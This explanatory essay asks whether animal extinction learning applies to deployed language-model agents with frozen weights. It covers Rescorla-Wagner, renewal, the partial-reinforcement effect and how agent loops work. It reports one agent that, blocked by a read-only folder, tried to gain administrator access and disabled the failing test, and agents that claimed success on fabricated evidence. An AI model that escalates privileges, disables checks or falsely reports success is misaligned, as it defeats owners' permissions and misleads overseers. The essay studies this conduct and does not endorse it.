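# Where the comparison between animal extinction learning and deployed language-model agents breaks down

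## The comparison and the terms it needs

A pigeon in a laboratory chamber pecks a lit disc on the wall, called the key, and grain drops into a feeder. The bird learns to peck steadily. When the experimenter disconnects the feeder, the pigeon keeps pecking for a while, then gradually slows until it has almost stopped. How long this takes depends partly on how regularly the grain used to come. Psychologists call this decline extinction, and theories of it go back to the first half of the twentieth century.

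A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. When asked to repair a bug, it may keep changing the code and rerunning the tests even after ten fixes have failed. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind. Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library, but the source folder was read-only and belonged to the administrator account. By the fifth step, the system had denied the agent's edit, shown who owned the folder and refused a command to change the permissions, so only a person with higher privileges could help. The agent retried the write anyway, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and stopped when it ran out of steps.

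Reinforcement learning, the training method behind many such agents, took its name from research on animals, and descriptions of it still draw on that research. The US science funder NSF compares a system in training to a person learning a new skill. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the computer scientists' abbreviation, RL, for animals that learn from reward. Such comparisons make it easy to explain an agent's persistence as one would a pigeon's, by saying that the agent continues through failure now because training rewarded it for doing so. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a preprint on how language models respond to rare faults, draws a similar parallel between the way stated confidence changed over a long run of trials and variable-ratio reinforcement, in which reward comes after an unpredictable number of responses, as on a slot machine. The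 same passage also offers a more ordinary explanation, that the model was continuing a pattern in the text it had already written. This explanation fits a follow-up run in which the confidence pattern did not appear.

### Reinforcement and extinction

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely in future. Grain reinforces pecking because pecking increases when grain follows it. The definition does not require the bird to enjoy the grain.

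The word "extinction" refers to both a procedure and a process, as *Extinction 101*, an introduction from the behavioural consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, explains. The procedure is to withhold reinforcement from behaviour that used to earn it, and the process is the decline that follows. Vinci, Sawyer and Yang (2021), in *Minding the Gap*, combine the two in one definition, in which someone withholds the reinforcement and the behaviour "eventually will cease". Combining them does little harm when the subject is an animal, because the procedure generally causes the decline. But an engineer can withhold every reward from a language model and see no decline, if nothing in the model changes as a result.

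Most studies measure extinction by the animal's behaviour. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* gives the example of a rat that has learned to run down a straight alley for food and, once the food is gone, gradually stops running to the end. The rat retains what it learned. The review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021) attributes the decline mainly to new learning that inhibits the old.

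*Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a paper on the use of learning principles in therapy, defines extinction as the end of the contingency between a response and its reinforcer. Aubrey Daniels International adds that the reinforcer may keep coming, as long as it no longer depends on the response. Ordinarily, a language model receives no reward for anything it does after release, including passing a test, so failing a test is not equivalent to an animal missing a food pellet. Taken literally, the definition would have the odd result that every use of a released model counts as extinction.

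A pigeon's persistence in pecking a key after the grain stops may not come entirely from a history of rewarded pecks. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment in which Brown and Jenkins lit a key and then delivered grain whether or not the birds pecked. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at least once in 160 trials, so some pecking comes from the pairing of light with food.

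Responding does not always fall as soon as reinforcement ends. Sometimes it rises temporarily first, which Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2023), in *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts*, call the extinction burst. Researchers do not agree on what counts as a burst even in animals and people, so it is hard to say whether a blocked agent that starts guessing passwords is showing one. *What is an extinction burst?*, a review, notes that researchers have seldom analysed the phenomenon. Lerman and Iwata counted a burst only where responding rose above the highest level seen during reinforcement. According to *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, that strict rule may partly explain why bursts look uncommon. *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, an experiment with people pressing a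 button, instead compared the force of responses in the first minute of extinction with that in the last minute of reward. Anyone who reports an extinction burst in a language model should also specify a measure, which cannot be force.

### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program that takes in some text and computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and computing again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and on its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. The context is the text the model can read at a given moment, including its own earlier actions and their results. (Psychologists also speak of context, meaning the surroundings in which an animal learned something. "Setting" is a less confusing word for that.)

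A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts one turn of the loop, with one piece of reasoning and one action, as a step. An episode is one run of the agent from receiving a task to stopping. An attempt is one try at the task within an episode, such as a candidate fix and the test run that checks it, and it may take several steps. An attempt is an agent's closest equivalent to a single peck, but the match is loose because successive fixes may differ in every line, while pecks are much alike.

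A little notation makes the division of labour exact. Chen and colleagues write *a*ₜ for the agent's action at step *t*, *o*ₜ for the feedback it receives, and *H*ₜ for the history, which holds the task description and every action and result so far. With θ for the weights, the probability of the next action is

P(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *H*ₜ, θ).

After release, θ normally stays fixed, and the weights are then called frozen. *H*ₜ grows with every step. When the next episode begins, it resets to the task description alone unless something carries the history over. In a long episode, the context may hold only part of *H*ₜ.

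Text alone can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Without any retraining, Chen and colleagues gave their agents an extra tool, with instructions, for handing a blocked task to a person. The share of runs that used up their whole budget of steps fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. The effect depended on the model's weights. It was close to zero for Qwen3-Coder-30B, because that model rarely used the tool.

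Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, a model learns to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, news stories and other documents. During 2024, companies began to spend a growing share of their training budgets on later stages, many of which use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model scores the results. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that text like that in the better-scoring attempts becomes more probable. Microsoft describes an agent that learns only whether it succeeded and so has to try again, often thousands of times, until small updates add up to a solution. Reward here is a number that a training program uses. It fits the definition of reinforcement because it makes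 what it follows more likely, and it normally disappears when training ends.

### The argument from trained persistence

An agent is tenacious if it continues to pursue a task after attempts at it have failed. The word describes behaviour and leaves aside the dispute over whether AI systems have real goals. The argument that trained agents will be tenacious runs as follows:

1. Training rewards agents that succeed after repeated failure.
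2. Animals with such histories persist when reward stops.
3. Agents are like animals in the relevant respects.
4. So trained agents will be tenacious.

Premise 1 is plausible, though most of the public evidence for it is indirect. Training of coding agents often rewards a patch for passing tests, regardless of the steps that led to it. Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks that Zhao and colleagues studied, is scored the same way, and 71 per cent of the successful runs recovered from at least one error. Those were test runs, but training that rewards success would reward similar runs, and would also tend to reward long ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that, on 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. This compares different agents, so the gap may only reflect stronger models working more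 thoroughly.

The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that developers train models largely on tasks the models usually fail, and that some training environments contain no simulated user to whom a model could report that it is stuck. Giving up is never rewarded in such an environment, so training can only reinforce sticking with the task. The essay calls this speculative. The argument doesn't rely on animal research, so its conclusion that training makes models tenacious could hold even if the comparison with animals fails.

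Premise 2 has a long experimental record. Behaviour rewarded only some of the time usually lasts longer after reward stops than behaviour rewarded every time, which is called the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. Robert Eisenberger's *Learned industriousness* (1992) adds that rewarding hard work makes effort feel less aversive.

As for the conclusion, agents do persist. Chen and colleagues planted obstacles in otherwise solvable repair tasks. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, 98.6 per cent of runs collected enough evidence to show this, yet 33.5 per cent of runs continued until they had used all 80 steps. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs and marked the point in each after which the agent never recovered. Only 18 per cent stopped soon after that point. The other 82 per cent is a poor measure of persistence because it includes agents that ran checks which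 could no longer change the outcome (28 per cent of failed runs) and agents that claimed success on fabricated evidence (15 per cent). Agents that mainly kept trying to solve the task, by repairing the wrong problem or repeating the same approach, account for 39 per cent of failed runs. The annotators also marked the point in hindsight, and outward signs of failure typically appeared a few steps after it.

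Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence they saw to training for completion, but they did not compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Studies that did so had mixed results. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning made agents more likely to continue with actions suited to an old task after the experimenters had replaced it with a new one, in all three environments tested. This is a kind of persistence, but it looks more like inattention to instructions than refusal to accept failure. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports on one coding agent whose handling of failure barely changed. It solved the task despite a failed command in 63.9 per cent of cases early in training and 66.8 per cent late, while its rate of rereading files it had edited rose from 73.6 to 98.1 per cent. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding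 Tasks* (2026), the median run on one benchmark fell from 150 steps to 98 after training. This shows that reinforcement learning need not make agents run for longer, though not that the model gives up sooner, since a model that solves more tasks has less occasion to persist.

Premise 3, which extends the animal evidence to machines, is the weakest part of the argument. *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* (2022) argues that current reinforcement learning resembles evolution more than an animal's learning by trial and error, because it needs a very large number of training episodes and produces brittle behaviour, whereas an animal needs only a few trials.

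That difference is real, but it does not by itself defeat the inference from animals to agents. A difference does that only if it removes something the animal result depends on, so that a history of reward could no longer produce persistence the way it does in animals. Slow learning does not obviously do this, since a habit that took a million episodes to form might persist through failure as well as one that took fifty.

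The comparison is more likely to break down over whether anything lasting changes, what makes effort a burden, and which unit of behaviour gets rewarded. An unrewarded peck changes the pigeon that makes the next one, but a failed fix usually leaves an agent's weights unchanged. Pecking uses the bird's energy and time, whereas effort is a burden to a model only to the extent that training penalised it. Grain follows a peck, but in training a model usually receives one reward for a whole episode, so nine failed fixes and a tenth that worked share a single score.

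These differences may not all count against tenacity. If failure leaves no trace in the weights, an agent cannot undergo extinction as the pigeon does, and the animal findings on how slowly extinction proceeds do not apply to it. But then its tenacity does not weaken from one episode to the next either, because an agent that has failed for a hundred users starts work for the next with the same weights it had for the first.

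## What happens in an animal when reward stops

Most discussions of extinction still begin with a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, although few researchers now think it gets extinction right. The rule gives an exact form to the idea that each unrewarded response removes a little of what the animal learned. Rescorla and Wagner wrote it for Pavlovian learning, in which a cue such as a tone comes before an outcome such as food or a shock regardless of what the animal does, but theories of rewarded action often use the same kind of rule.

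### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

The rule gives the change in learning on a single trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

V is the strength of the association between the cue and the outcome. λ is the most that the outcome can support, usually 1 when it arrives and 0 when it doesn't. α reflects how noticeable the cue is and β how quickly the animal learns about the outcome, and their product is the fraction of the gap that closes on each trial. The gap itself, λ − V, is the prediction error, or what happened minus what the animal expected. (Algorithms that train language models often use a similar difference.)

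Suppose training has brought V to 0.80, αβ is 0.3, and the food stops, so that λ is 0.

- Trial 1: ΔV = 0.3 × (0 − 0.80) = −0.24, so V falls to 0.56.
- Trial 2: ΔV = 0.3 × (0 − 0.56) = −0.17, so V falls to 0.39.
- Trial 3: ΔV = 0.3 × (0 − 0.39) = −0.12, so V falls to 0.27.

Each trial removes 30 per cent of the remaining V. After eight trials V is below 0.05, and after twenty it is below 0.001. V falls steeply at first and then levels off, roughly as an animal's response rate does.

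The rule represents the association by a single number, V, so an animal whose V has returned to zero is the same as one that was never trained. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, call this the assumption that "extinction is unlearning" and regard it as the main weakness of the rule and of many models like it. If it were true, extinguished behaviour would not return until the animal learned it again.

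### Behaviour that comes back

Extinguished behaviour often returns. The simplest case is spontaneous recovery, discovered by Pavlov, in which the behaviour returns after a rest. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which university students clicked a mouse to shoot at enemy vehicles in a computer game. While the shots destroyed vehicles, the students clicked more than 100 times a minute. When the shots stopped working, clicking fell below 20 a minute. Two days later, with the shots still useless, it rose above 40. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't explain this rise, because nothing relevant had happened in between and the rule has no term for the passage of time.

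A change of setting can have a similar effect, called renewal. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) describes an experiment by Crombag and Shaham in which rats pressed a lever for an intravenous mixture of heroin and cocaine. After 10 training sessions, the rats had 20 sessions in which the lever delivered nothing, with some rats in the original chamber and others in a different one. Pressing declined at the same rate in both groups. The experimenters then tested the rats in the original chamber, still without any drug. Those that had undergone extinction in the different chamber again pressed about as fast as they had at the start of extinction.

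Renewal isn't always so strong. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) trained six rats to press the middle one of five levers for condensed milk. They ran extinction in a second chamber with different lights, walls and smell, then returned the rats to the first. Pressing recovered to at most a quarter of its training rate, and the rise was statistically significant only when the researchers averaged the first two days of the test, not on the first day alone. But for most of the rats, the pattern of presses across the five levers also shifted back towards the training pattern, which is hard to explain by a general increase in activity.

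Longer extinction does not seem to prevent renewal. Bouton cites one experiment in which fear of a cue disappeared after about 20 extinction trials but returned in the original chamber even after 84. Other researchers found renewal after more than 160 trials, and it was no weaker after 100 trials than after 20. By the figures above, there would be no response left to renew after 100 trials.

In reinstatement, the outcome itself brings the behaviour back. The usual design, as Bouton sets it out, pairs a tone with a shock until a rat fears the tone, then presents the tone alone until the fear has gone. The experimenter next gives a few shocks without the tone. When the rat hears the tone again, often a day later, it is afraid. Bouton's laboratory saw this only when the extra shocks came in the chamber where the test took place, which suggests that the rat had learned to expect shocks there.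 That expectation does much less to a tone that has not been through extinction, so the result is not simply one fear added to another. (A later study found a second route, by which fear can return in other chambers too.)

Resurgence is the return of an earlier behaviour when the behaviour that replaced it stops being rewarded. Benavides and colleagues describe an experiment by Diaz and others in which rats first earned food by pressing the central lever in a row of seven. Lever presses then stopped producing food, but pulling a chain produced it instead. When chain pulling stopped producing food too, the rats went back to the levers for a time, and spread their presses across the row much as they had in training.

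Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested resurgence and spontaneous recovery together, in a game in which 80 students clicked one of two buttons to shoot down planes. Every student learned to use one button, which then stopped working while the second one worked. The test came either immediately or 48 hours later, and the second button either kept working or stopped. Averaged over four test trials, students clicked the first button more after the delay and more when the second button stopped working, and they clicked it most when both happened. The researchers found no clear resurgence on the first test trial alone, and turned to the average afterwards. They reasoned that a student has to click the second button at least once to find out that it no longer works. That is sensible, but it would have been better to choose the measure in advance.

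### Can the rule be rescued?

This evidence counts against unlearning, but it may count less decisively against some versions of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. When several cues are present, the V in the bracket is the sum of their strengths, and the chamber counts as a cue. Suppose a tone with a strength of 0.80 undergoes extinction in a new chamber with a strength of zero, and the animal learns about both equally fast, so both lose the same amount on each trial. Learning stops when the tone reaches 0.40 and the chamber −0.40, because their strengths then sum to zero and the animal expects no reward. The tone still has half its original strength when it is presented outside that chamber.

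This gives a kind of renewal, but still no spontaneous recovery, since neither number changes while the animal rests. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* adds the assumption that the chamber's negative strength decays over time. If so, less fear should recover during a rest when the animal is tested in a different chamber, where that decay makes no difference. When the paper appeared, its authors knew of no experiment that had tested this.

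Even under the repaired rule, behaviour returns because part of the original learning survived. Hardly anyone disputes that some of it survives ordinary extinction. It is less certain whether the original learning ever weakens, and *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* notes that recent data point to some erasure of fear in certain cases.

### New learning that belongs to a setting

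Mark Bouton proposes instead that the animal keeps what it first learned and learns something new during extinction. A tone that once meant "shock" now also means "no shock", and the setting determines which meaning the animal retrieves. Bouton compares this to a shout of "Fire!", which gets one reaction in a cinema and another at a shooting range.

Animals retrieve what they learned first quite well in new places, while what they learned in extinction depends much more on where they learned it. Crombag and Shaham's rats pressed just as readily in a new chamber as in the old one, but extinction in the new chamber did not carry over when they returned to the old one.

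Bouton extends the idea to time. An animal's circumstances gradually change over hours and days, so a test after a long rest in effect takes place in a new setting, and spontaneous recovery is renewal caused by a change of time rather than place. If that is right, a reminder of extinction should weaken both spontaneous recovery and renewal. Cody Brooks and colleagues presented a brief extra cue occasionally during extinction and again just before the test. Less behaviour returned, both after a delay and after a change of chamber.

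Relearning is a harder test of the account. If the old learning survives, an animal should relearn quickly once reward resumes, and rabbits trained to blink at a cue do. But in fear experiments with many extinction trials, relearning can be slower than the original learning. Bouton argues that the animal is still retrieving what it learned during extinction. Since the account can then explain both fast and slow relearning, it needs independent evidence of what the animal is retrieving. The finding that relearning is less slow after a change of chamber provides some of that evidence.

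Bouton's parallel between time and place may also be too simple. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* cites a study in which changing the intervals between fear training and extinction altered spontaneous recovery but left renewal about the same. It also cites experiments in which damage to the hippocampus could abolish renewal but not reinstatement, and damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, could do the reverse. The ways behaviour returns probably do not all share one mechanism, even if they all show that learning survived.

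Bouton's definition of a setting includes the chamber, the effects of a drug, the time and even what happened on recent trials. With a definition this broad, almost any return of behaviour will coincide with some change of setting, so the claim that the change caused the return could become impossible to refute.

Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, compared two possible contexts for extinction, the bird's location and the colour of the screen it pecked. Seven pigeons moved about a cross-shaped arena 3.5 metres wide, in which each arm had its own coloured light and a large shape on a monitor. Small touchscreens were mounted near the floor. In one arm, the birds learned to peck one of two new pictures on a white screen for food. Extinction then took place in another arm, on a screen of a different colour. For the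 test, the experimenters restored only one feature of training, either returning the bird to the original arm with the extinction colour on the screen, or keeping it in the extinction arm and turning the screen white.

The birds made an average of 14.17 responses to the old picture when only the screen colour had changed back, and 7.03 when they were back in the original arm. The arm should have mattered more if a setting is the background to learning, as is usually assumed. In a second experiment, the screen had its distinctive colour during extinction only while the bird was starting a trial, and turned white a few seconds before the bird chose a picture. Restoring the old colour in that experiment produced no renewal.

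Peschken and colleagues conclude that no stimulus is inherently a setting. Animals learn which features go with extinction, and they learn more about features that are present when they respond and see the result. The second experiment isn't conclusive, however, because all seven birds did it after the first, and renewal was weakening with repetition anyway.

### Two ways to respond to a surprise

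Gershman and colleagues approach the same problem from the animal's side. In their model, an animal sorts its experience by guessing at the hidden situation behind it, which they call a latent cause. For a rat with a lever, the causes might amount to "the feeder is on" and "the feeder is off". The animal keeps a separate association for each cause, and its expectation of reward is an average of these, weighted by how probable it thinks each cause is:

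expected reward = Σₖ P(cause *k*) × *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the strength of the association under cause *k*. With only one cause, the model works almost exactly like the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

If an animal can infer more than one cause, it can respond to a missing reward either by weakening the old association or by inferring a new cause and leaving the old association alone. In the model, animals prefer few causes to many, so the first few omissions mostly weaken the old association. As surprising omissions accumulate, a new cause becomes the better explanation, and with further omissions the animal learns about that cause instead.

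The model also assumes that events close together in time probably share a cause, which produces spontaneous recovery. It weights each past trial in proportion to one over the time since that trial. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the training happened at one moment, that an equal number of extinction trials happened exactly 24 hours later, and that the animal considers only two causes, one for training and one for extinction. One hour after extinction, the weights are 1 for extinction and 1/25 for training, so the training cause has a probability of about 4 per cent. After two days the weights are 1/48 and 1/72, and the probability is 40 per cent. After ten days it is 48 per cent. If the association is 0.80 under the training cause and zero under the extinction cause, expected reward rises from 0.03 to 0.32 and then to 0.38, although the animal has learned nothing in the meantime.

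The probability in this example can approach 50 per cent but never pass it, so recovery should always be partial. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge a few reports of apparently complete recovery, which they say their model cannot explain. Bouton's laboratory has seen responses on the first test trial that were as strong as at the end of training, though usually not on the second.

The model predicts better than its rivals when unlearning should occur. A small surprise barely changes the old association, and a very large one leads the animal to infer a new cause, so the old association should weaken most after a medium-sized surprise. This may explain why, in rats and people, presenting a feared cue once and then waiting between ten minutes and an hour before starting ordinary extinction leaves less fear at a later test. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, that single presentation is one more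 extinction trial and should have no special effect. The model can reproduce the result, but its settings were chosen by hand to match the general pattern of findings, not the exact sizes of effects.

### Why irregular reward makes behaviour last

The partial-reinforcement extinction effect is another problem for the Rescorla–Wagner rule. After reward stops, animals that were rewarded on only some trials usually keep responding for longer than animals that were rewarded on every trial, but the rule predicts the opposite. Reward on every trial takes V towards 1, while reward on a quarter of trials, with the same learning rate throughout, leaves V fluctuating around 0.25. If αβ is 0.3, V then takes seven unrewarded trials to fall from 1 to below 0.1, but only three to fall that low from 0.25.

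Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, tested four pigeons. When a screen showed a rectangle of one colour, pecking a white key produced grain on every trial. With another colour, it produced grain on about a quarter of trials. After 12 daily sessions, pecking no longer produced grain with either colour. Over the next six days, pecking, measured as a share of pecking on the first day of extinction, fell more slowly with the colour that had accompanied grain on only about a quarter of trials.

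That choice of measure matters because, on the first day, the birds pecked in a large burst during the colour that had always been rewarded but not during the other. Some of the faster decline is therefore a fall from a higher starting point, as Seitz and colleagues point out. For this reason, and because it used only four birds, the experiment is better evidence about the causes of the effect than about its size.

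Hogarth and Villeval (2010), in *Intermittent Reinforcement and the Persistence of Behavior*, looked for the effect in 210 people doing tedious work for money. In each two-minute period, participants counted letters in a meaningless paragraph. They had to complete 15 periods and could leave any time after that, but they lost one point for each period they started. One group earned a point per correct answer in every period. The other two groups earned three points per correct answer in one period out of three, either in a fixed rotation or at random. Participants learned only at the end of a period whether it had paid. Payment stopped after period 20, and nobody told the participants. The session ended at period 35.

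| Payment up to period 20 | People | Left before payment stopped | Still working at period 35 | Average last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 89 | 20% | 2% | 23.18 |
| Every third period | 36 | 25% | 8% | 26.44 |
| One in three, at random | 85 | 36% | 20% | 25.48 |

In the group with regular pay, the most common time to leave was after period 22, and only 29 per cent stayed beyond period 25. Those who stayed made less effort, while people with irregular pay kept up their performance. The effect therefore appears in people, but the averages differ by only two or three periods. Random pay produced the most persistent workers, but it also produced the quickest quitters and drove more people away before the money stopped.

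### Frustration, memory or a change that is hard to notice

Abram Amsel's explanation rests on frustration. An animal that expects food and doesn't get it becomes frustrated, and the feeling lasts into the next trial. If reward is irregular, the next trial sometimes pays, so the animal comes to associate frustration with reward. When extinction begins, every trial is frustrating, and frustration now prompts the animal to respond. An animal with a history of constant reward never learned to respond while frustrated. (Eisenberger's learned industriousness gives the sensation of effort a related role.)

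In John Capaldi's theory, the cue is a memory instead of the feeling. An animal that remembers going unrewarded on the last trial and is rewarded on this one learns that reward can follow non-reward. During extinction, it remembers many unrewarded trials, and each memory acts as a cue to respond again. Both theories depend on the order of trials, because the animal must experience reward after non-reward.

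In 1999, Rescorla tested whether frustration or the memory of failure explains why animals persist longer after unreliable reward. He trained each pigeon with one cue that was always followed by reward and another that was followed by reward only sometimes, mixing the two kinds of trial in the same session. Trials with the reliable cue often came straight after an unrewarded trial with the unreliable one, so frustration or the memory of failure should have become a signal for reward with both cues, and the pigeons should have persisted equally with both. Instead, they persisted longer with the unreliable cue. Seitz and colleagues list several replications in rats. Frustration and memory may still play a part when different animals have different histories, but neither can be the whole explanation.

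Another possibility is that an animal stops responding when it notices that conditions have changed, and that sparse reward makes the change harder to notice. Psychologists call this the discrimination hypothesis. If every response has been rewarded, a single failure is new. If each response had a one-in-four chance of reward, ten failures in a row would still happen by luck about 6 per cent of the time. An animal can track rewards and failures separately for each cue, so the hypothesis is consistent with Rescorla's result.

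The discrimination explanation also fits another condition in the pigeon experiment, which Seitz and colleagues designed to test a different explanation. They think that irregular reward builds up inhibition of the response during training, which leaves less for extinction to add and so slows the decline. To prevent this inhibition, they used a third colour that also came with food on about a quarter of trials, but removed the key on all the others so that the birds could not peck without reward. In extinction, pecking during this colour declined about as fast as during the colour that had always been rewarded. Frustration and memory of non-reward should have slowed the decline, since the birds had still seen the colour many times without getting food. But the result doesn't separate inhibition from discrimination, because pecking had always been rewarded when the key was present during that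 colour, so the first unrewarded peck was as new to the birds as it was after constant reward.

The letter-counting experiment gives mixed evidence for the discrimination hypothesis. Someone who knew the fixed rotation could have detected the change at period 23, the first period that should have paid and didn't. People in that group on average stayed past period 26, and did not leave detectably sooner than people with random pay. They had probably not spotted the rotation, since they worked no harder after two unpaid periods, when a paid one was due. Hogarth and Villeval also show that a person who averaged over all past periods would have reason to stay to the end under either regular or rotating pay. To leave earlier, people must give more weight to recent periods or watch for a change. Hogarth and Villeval prefer an explanation based on the earnings people had come to expect.

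The effect may also not last in an animal that has been through extinction many times, because the animal has had practice at recognising extinction. Seitz and colleagues discuss an experiment by John Nevin in which pigeons went through training and extinction repeatedly. The pigeons showed a small partial-reinforcement effect on days 2 to 5, and what Seitz and colleagues describe as a reversal by days 75 to 125.

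### What extinction requires

These theories differ on what an animal learns when reward stops, but in all of them the animal must register the outcome. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a missing reward has an effect only if the animal expected one, so an animal with V at zero learns nothing from it. In the letter-counting experiment, people found out after every period whether it had been rewarded. The pigeons that saw a colour without a key had many trials without food but no unrewarded pecks to learn from, and this history did not make them persistent later.

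Extinction also requires a lasting change in the animal. The change may be a weaker association, a new inhibitory one or a belief in a new latent cause, but it has to last across trials and sessions. Crombag and Shaham's rats had 20 extinction sessions, and their pressing could decline from session to session only because the earlier sessions had changed them. If the rats' brains had returned every night to their state at the end of training, every session would have looked like the first. Spontaneous recovery is a partial return to that state, but the students who came back after two days still clicked less than half as fast as they had when their shots were working.

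Finally, the same animal has to meet the situation again. One pigeon's unrewarded pecks don't affect the pigeon in the next chamber, which will start from its own history of reward. The animal also has to treat the new occasion as the same situation, or what it learned in extinction may not affect its behavior. A rat that was rewarded for pressing a lever in one chamber can go through 20 sessions without reward in a different chamber, nearly stop pressing, and start again when someone returns it to the first.

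## Why failure leaves no trace in frozen weights

A language-model agent in ordinary use does not meet the requirements for extinction. It receives no reward that could be withheld, and failure does not change it in any lasting way, so repeated exposure to the same situation has no cumulative effect. These reasons lie in how the software works, so they are easier to establish than most claims about what an animal has learned.

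### One step of a deployed agent

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how it runs. Suppose a user has asked it to repair a failing test and its first fix has just failed. The next step goes like this:

1. The software on the user's machine assembles the prompt, which contains the instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request, and the actions and results so far.
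2. OpenAI's server turns this text into tokens, each represented by an integer.
3. The server runs the tokens through the model's weights, which give a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.
4. The finished output is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool, such as a command that reruns the tests.
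5. If it is a request, the software runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the server.

The server reads the weights at the third step without changing them. The message that the test failed arrives at the fifth step as a line of text and is added to the context, just as the contents of a README file would be. Nothing in the loop scores the result, compares it with an expected result or adjusts the model.

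The server doesn't even need to store the previous step. OpenAI offers an option to keep the earlier conversation on the server, but Bolin explains that Codex does not use it, mainly so that every request is complete in itself. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for the Claude models, where the developer sends the full history with each request. Anthropic is also testing a feature that stores the conversation on its side, but a stored thread expires five minutes after the last request, and storing it does not change the model.

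To save time and money, the server can keep some of its calculations from one request and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. It would get the same results by calculating them again, so this cache is not a trace of experience. Reusing the calculations speeds up the eleventh attempt but does not make it less likely.

### No reward to withdraw

When a test fails in training, the agent usually receives the error message as text, and a separate program uses the test results to score the episode. After release, the agent still receives the message, but normally nothing scores the episode, because the scoring program is part of training. So an agent can respond to a failure, sometimes very sensibly, even though no reward has been withheld.

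Frozen models keep the behaviors that training rewarded, even though the rewards stopped when training ended, which fits a literal definition of extinction. If extinction were really happening, a released model would gradually stop writing working code and answering questions, and it would decline fastest on the tasks people gave it most often.

Some users do rate what an agent has done, and a company may use the ratings to train a later model. Until that training happens, a bad rating does not change the weights of the model that received it.

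### No change that lasts

To learn from a failed episode, a model would need a score for the episode, a calculation of how each weight affected the probability of the agent's actions, and a program to update the weights. Ordinary use includes none of these, so after a failure the agent can draw only on the record in its context.

Anthropic lets developers write the model's earlier messages, so a developer can give a model a conversation in which it has already tried and failed ten times, even though it never made those attempts. The model's next-token probabilities depend only on the context and the weights, so identical text produces identical probabilities whether the model or the developer wrote the failures. If the developer deletes the failures from the context, no trace of them remains in the model. A pigeon, by contrast, has to make the ten unrewarded pecks itself, and an experimenter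 cannot erase them afterwards.

Some deployments add a way to carry a failure past the usual reset between episodes. For example, an agent may save notes to a file, a system may continue training during use, or a company may retrain the model on old conversations.

The requirement that the same individual meets the situation again is hard to apply to software. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, each task given to Codex's cloud version runs in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and a user can have several running at once. A popular model may be working on thousands of tasks at once. It matters little whether these count as thousands of agents or one agent in thousands of places, because an episode that fails at noon can't affect one that started at 11.55, and under frozen weights it can't affect one that starts at 12.05 either.

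### A thousand episodes of one impossible task

Imagine giving an agent the same impossible task 1,000 times, in separate episodes. Every episode starts from the same context, on a computer with the same files, and the server uses the same rule for choosing tokens. In the notation introduced earlier, the probability of any particular course of events is

P(episode) = ∏ₜ P(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *H*ₜ, θ) × P(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *H*ₜ, *a*ₜ₊₁).

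The first factor is the model's choice of action, given the history and the weights. The second is the computer's response to that action. The symbol ∏ multiplies the factors for all the steps. The task description *H*₀ and the weights θ are the same in every episode. The episode number does not appear in the formula, so the thousandth episode has the same distribution of outcomes as the first.

Episodes will still differ, because the choice of tokens involves chance. Chen and colleagues found that, overall, 33.5 per cent of episodes ran to their step limit when only outside help could remove the obstacle. If every episode had that chance of reaching its limit, about 33 or 34 of the first hundred would do so, and about as many of the last hundred. Each count would typically vary by about five through chance alone, so 29 in the first hundred and 38 in the last would not indicate a trend.

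Suppose instead that each failed episode reduced the probability of running to the limit by 1 per cent of its current value. About 21 of the first hundred episodes would run to the limit. By episode 1,000 the probability would have fallen to about one in 70,000 (0.335 × 0.99⁹⁹⁹), and almost certainly none of the last hundred would run to the limit. Even very weak extinction would therefore be easy to see over 1,000 episodes.

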